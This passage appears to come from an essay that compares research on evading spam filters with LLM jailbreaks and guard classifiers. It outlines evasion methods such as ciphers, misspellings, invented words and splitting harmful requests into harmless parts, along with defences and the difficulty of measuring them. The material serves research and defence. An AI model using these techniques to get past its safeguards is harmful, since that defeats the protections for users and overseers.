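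A request for an insult is closer to spam, where blocking a legitimate message is worse than missing a bad one, while the opposite is closer to true of a request for help with a chemical weapon. But a guard that blocked every request with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful might refuse many innocent questions, which is a good reason to confine such strictness to a few subjects. A miss also does more harm if the model can act. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a jailbreak that would only produce forbidden text in a simple chatbot can become a command to read, write, send or execute something when the model is connected to other software.

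### Predictions or hindsight?

None of the older papers was about chatbots. Lowd and Meek mentioned language models, but as a tool that spammers might use to turn a list of harmless words into plausible sentences. Researchers were slow to apply lessons from spam even to problems more like it than chatbots are. In 2018, thirteen years after Lowd and Meek's study, Gröndahl and colleagues complained that work on hate speech had neglected the parallel with spam. They also said that their attacks would work on other text classifiers. Guard models are text classifiers, so this comes close to predicting that the attacks would work on them. Safety training is less similar to anything they described.

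At least one paper connected filter evasion to generative models before 2023. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) found that image generators could respond consistently to invented words that mean nothing to people. It concluded that keyword blocklists were insufficient and suggested checking the generated images as well. The paper thus anticipated both the use of output guards and the weaker limit on disguise, since a disguised word no longer had to make sense to people.

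In October 2023, after researchers had reported that ciphers worked as jailbreaks, *SmoothLLM* linked jailbreaks to the earlier research on misspellings and synonyms. The paper noted that the older defences relied almost entirely on retraining, argued that this was a poor fit for such large and opaque models, and proposed a defence that didn't need it. Companies have since applied Lowd and Meek's remedy of retraining to a smaller guard model instead of the whole language model.

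Old claims are a weak test, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can pick the ones that fit, and the claim that nobody can list every variant was almost certain to hold. Forecasts are a better test. In January 2025, Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences, meaning safety designed in from the start, ideally with formal guarantees. Later that year, as predicted, the UK's AI Security Institute was still breaking every system it tested, though some took far longer than before. Part of that improvement came from trained classifiers, which offer no formal guarantees.

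Rando and colleagues doubt that the older contest offers much guidance for language models. They argue that even its simple, well-defined problems remain largely unsolved, and that those of language models are harder to define, solve and measure. They also discuss the opposite view, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent because a model should never give certain answers in any context, but reply that a user can divide a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own.

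Their point about measurement is hard to dismiss. Dalvi and colleagues could count exactly how many of 481 spam messages got through, but a jailbreak's success rate depends on who judges the answers and what they count as harmful. Companies may also change their models between tests without saying so. Even a large fall in the published rates could therefore be partly due to judges counting fewer answers as harmful.
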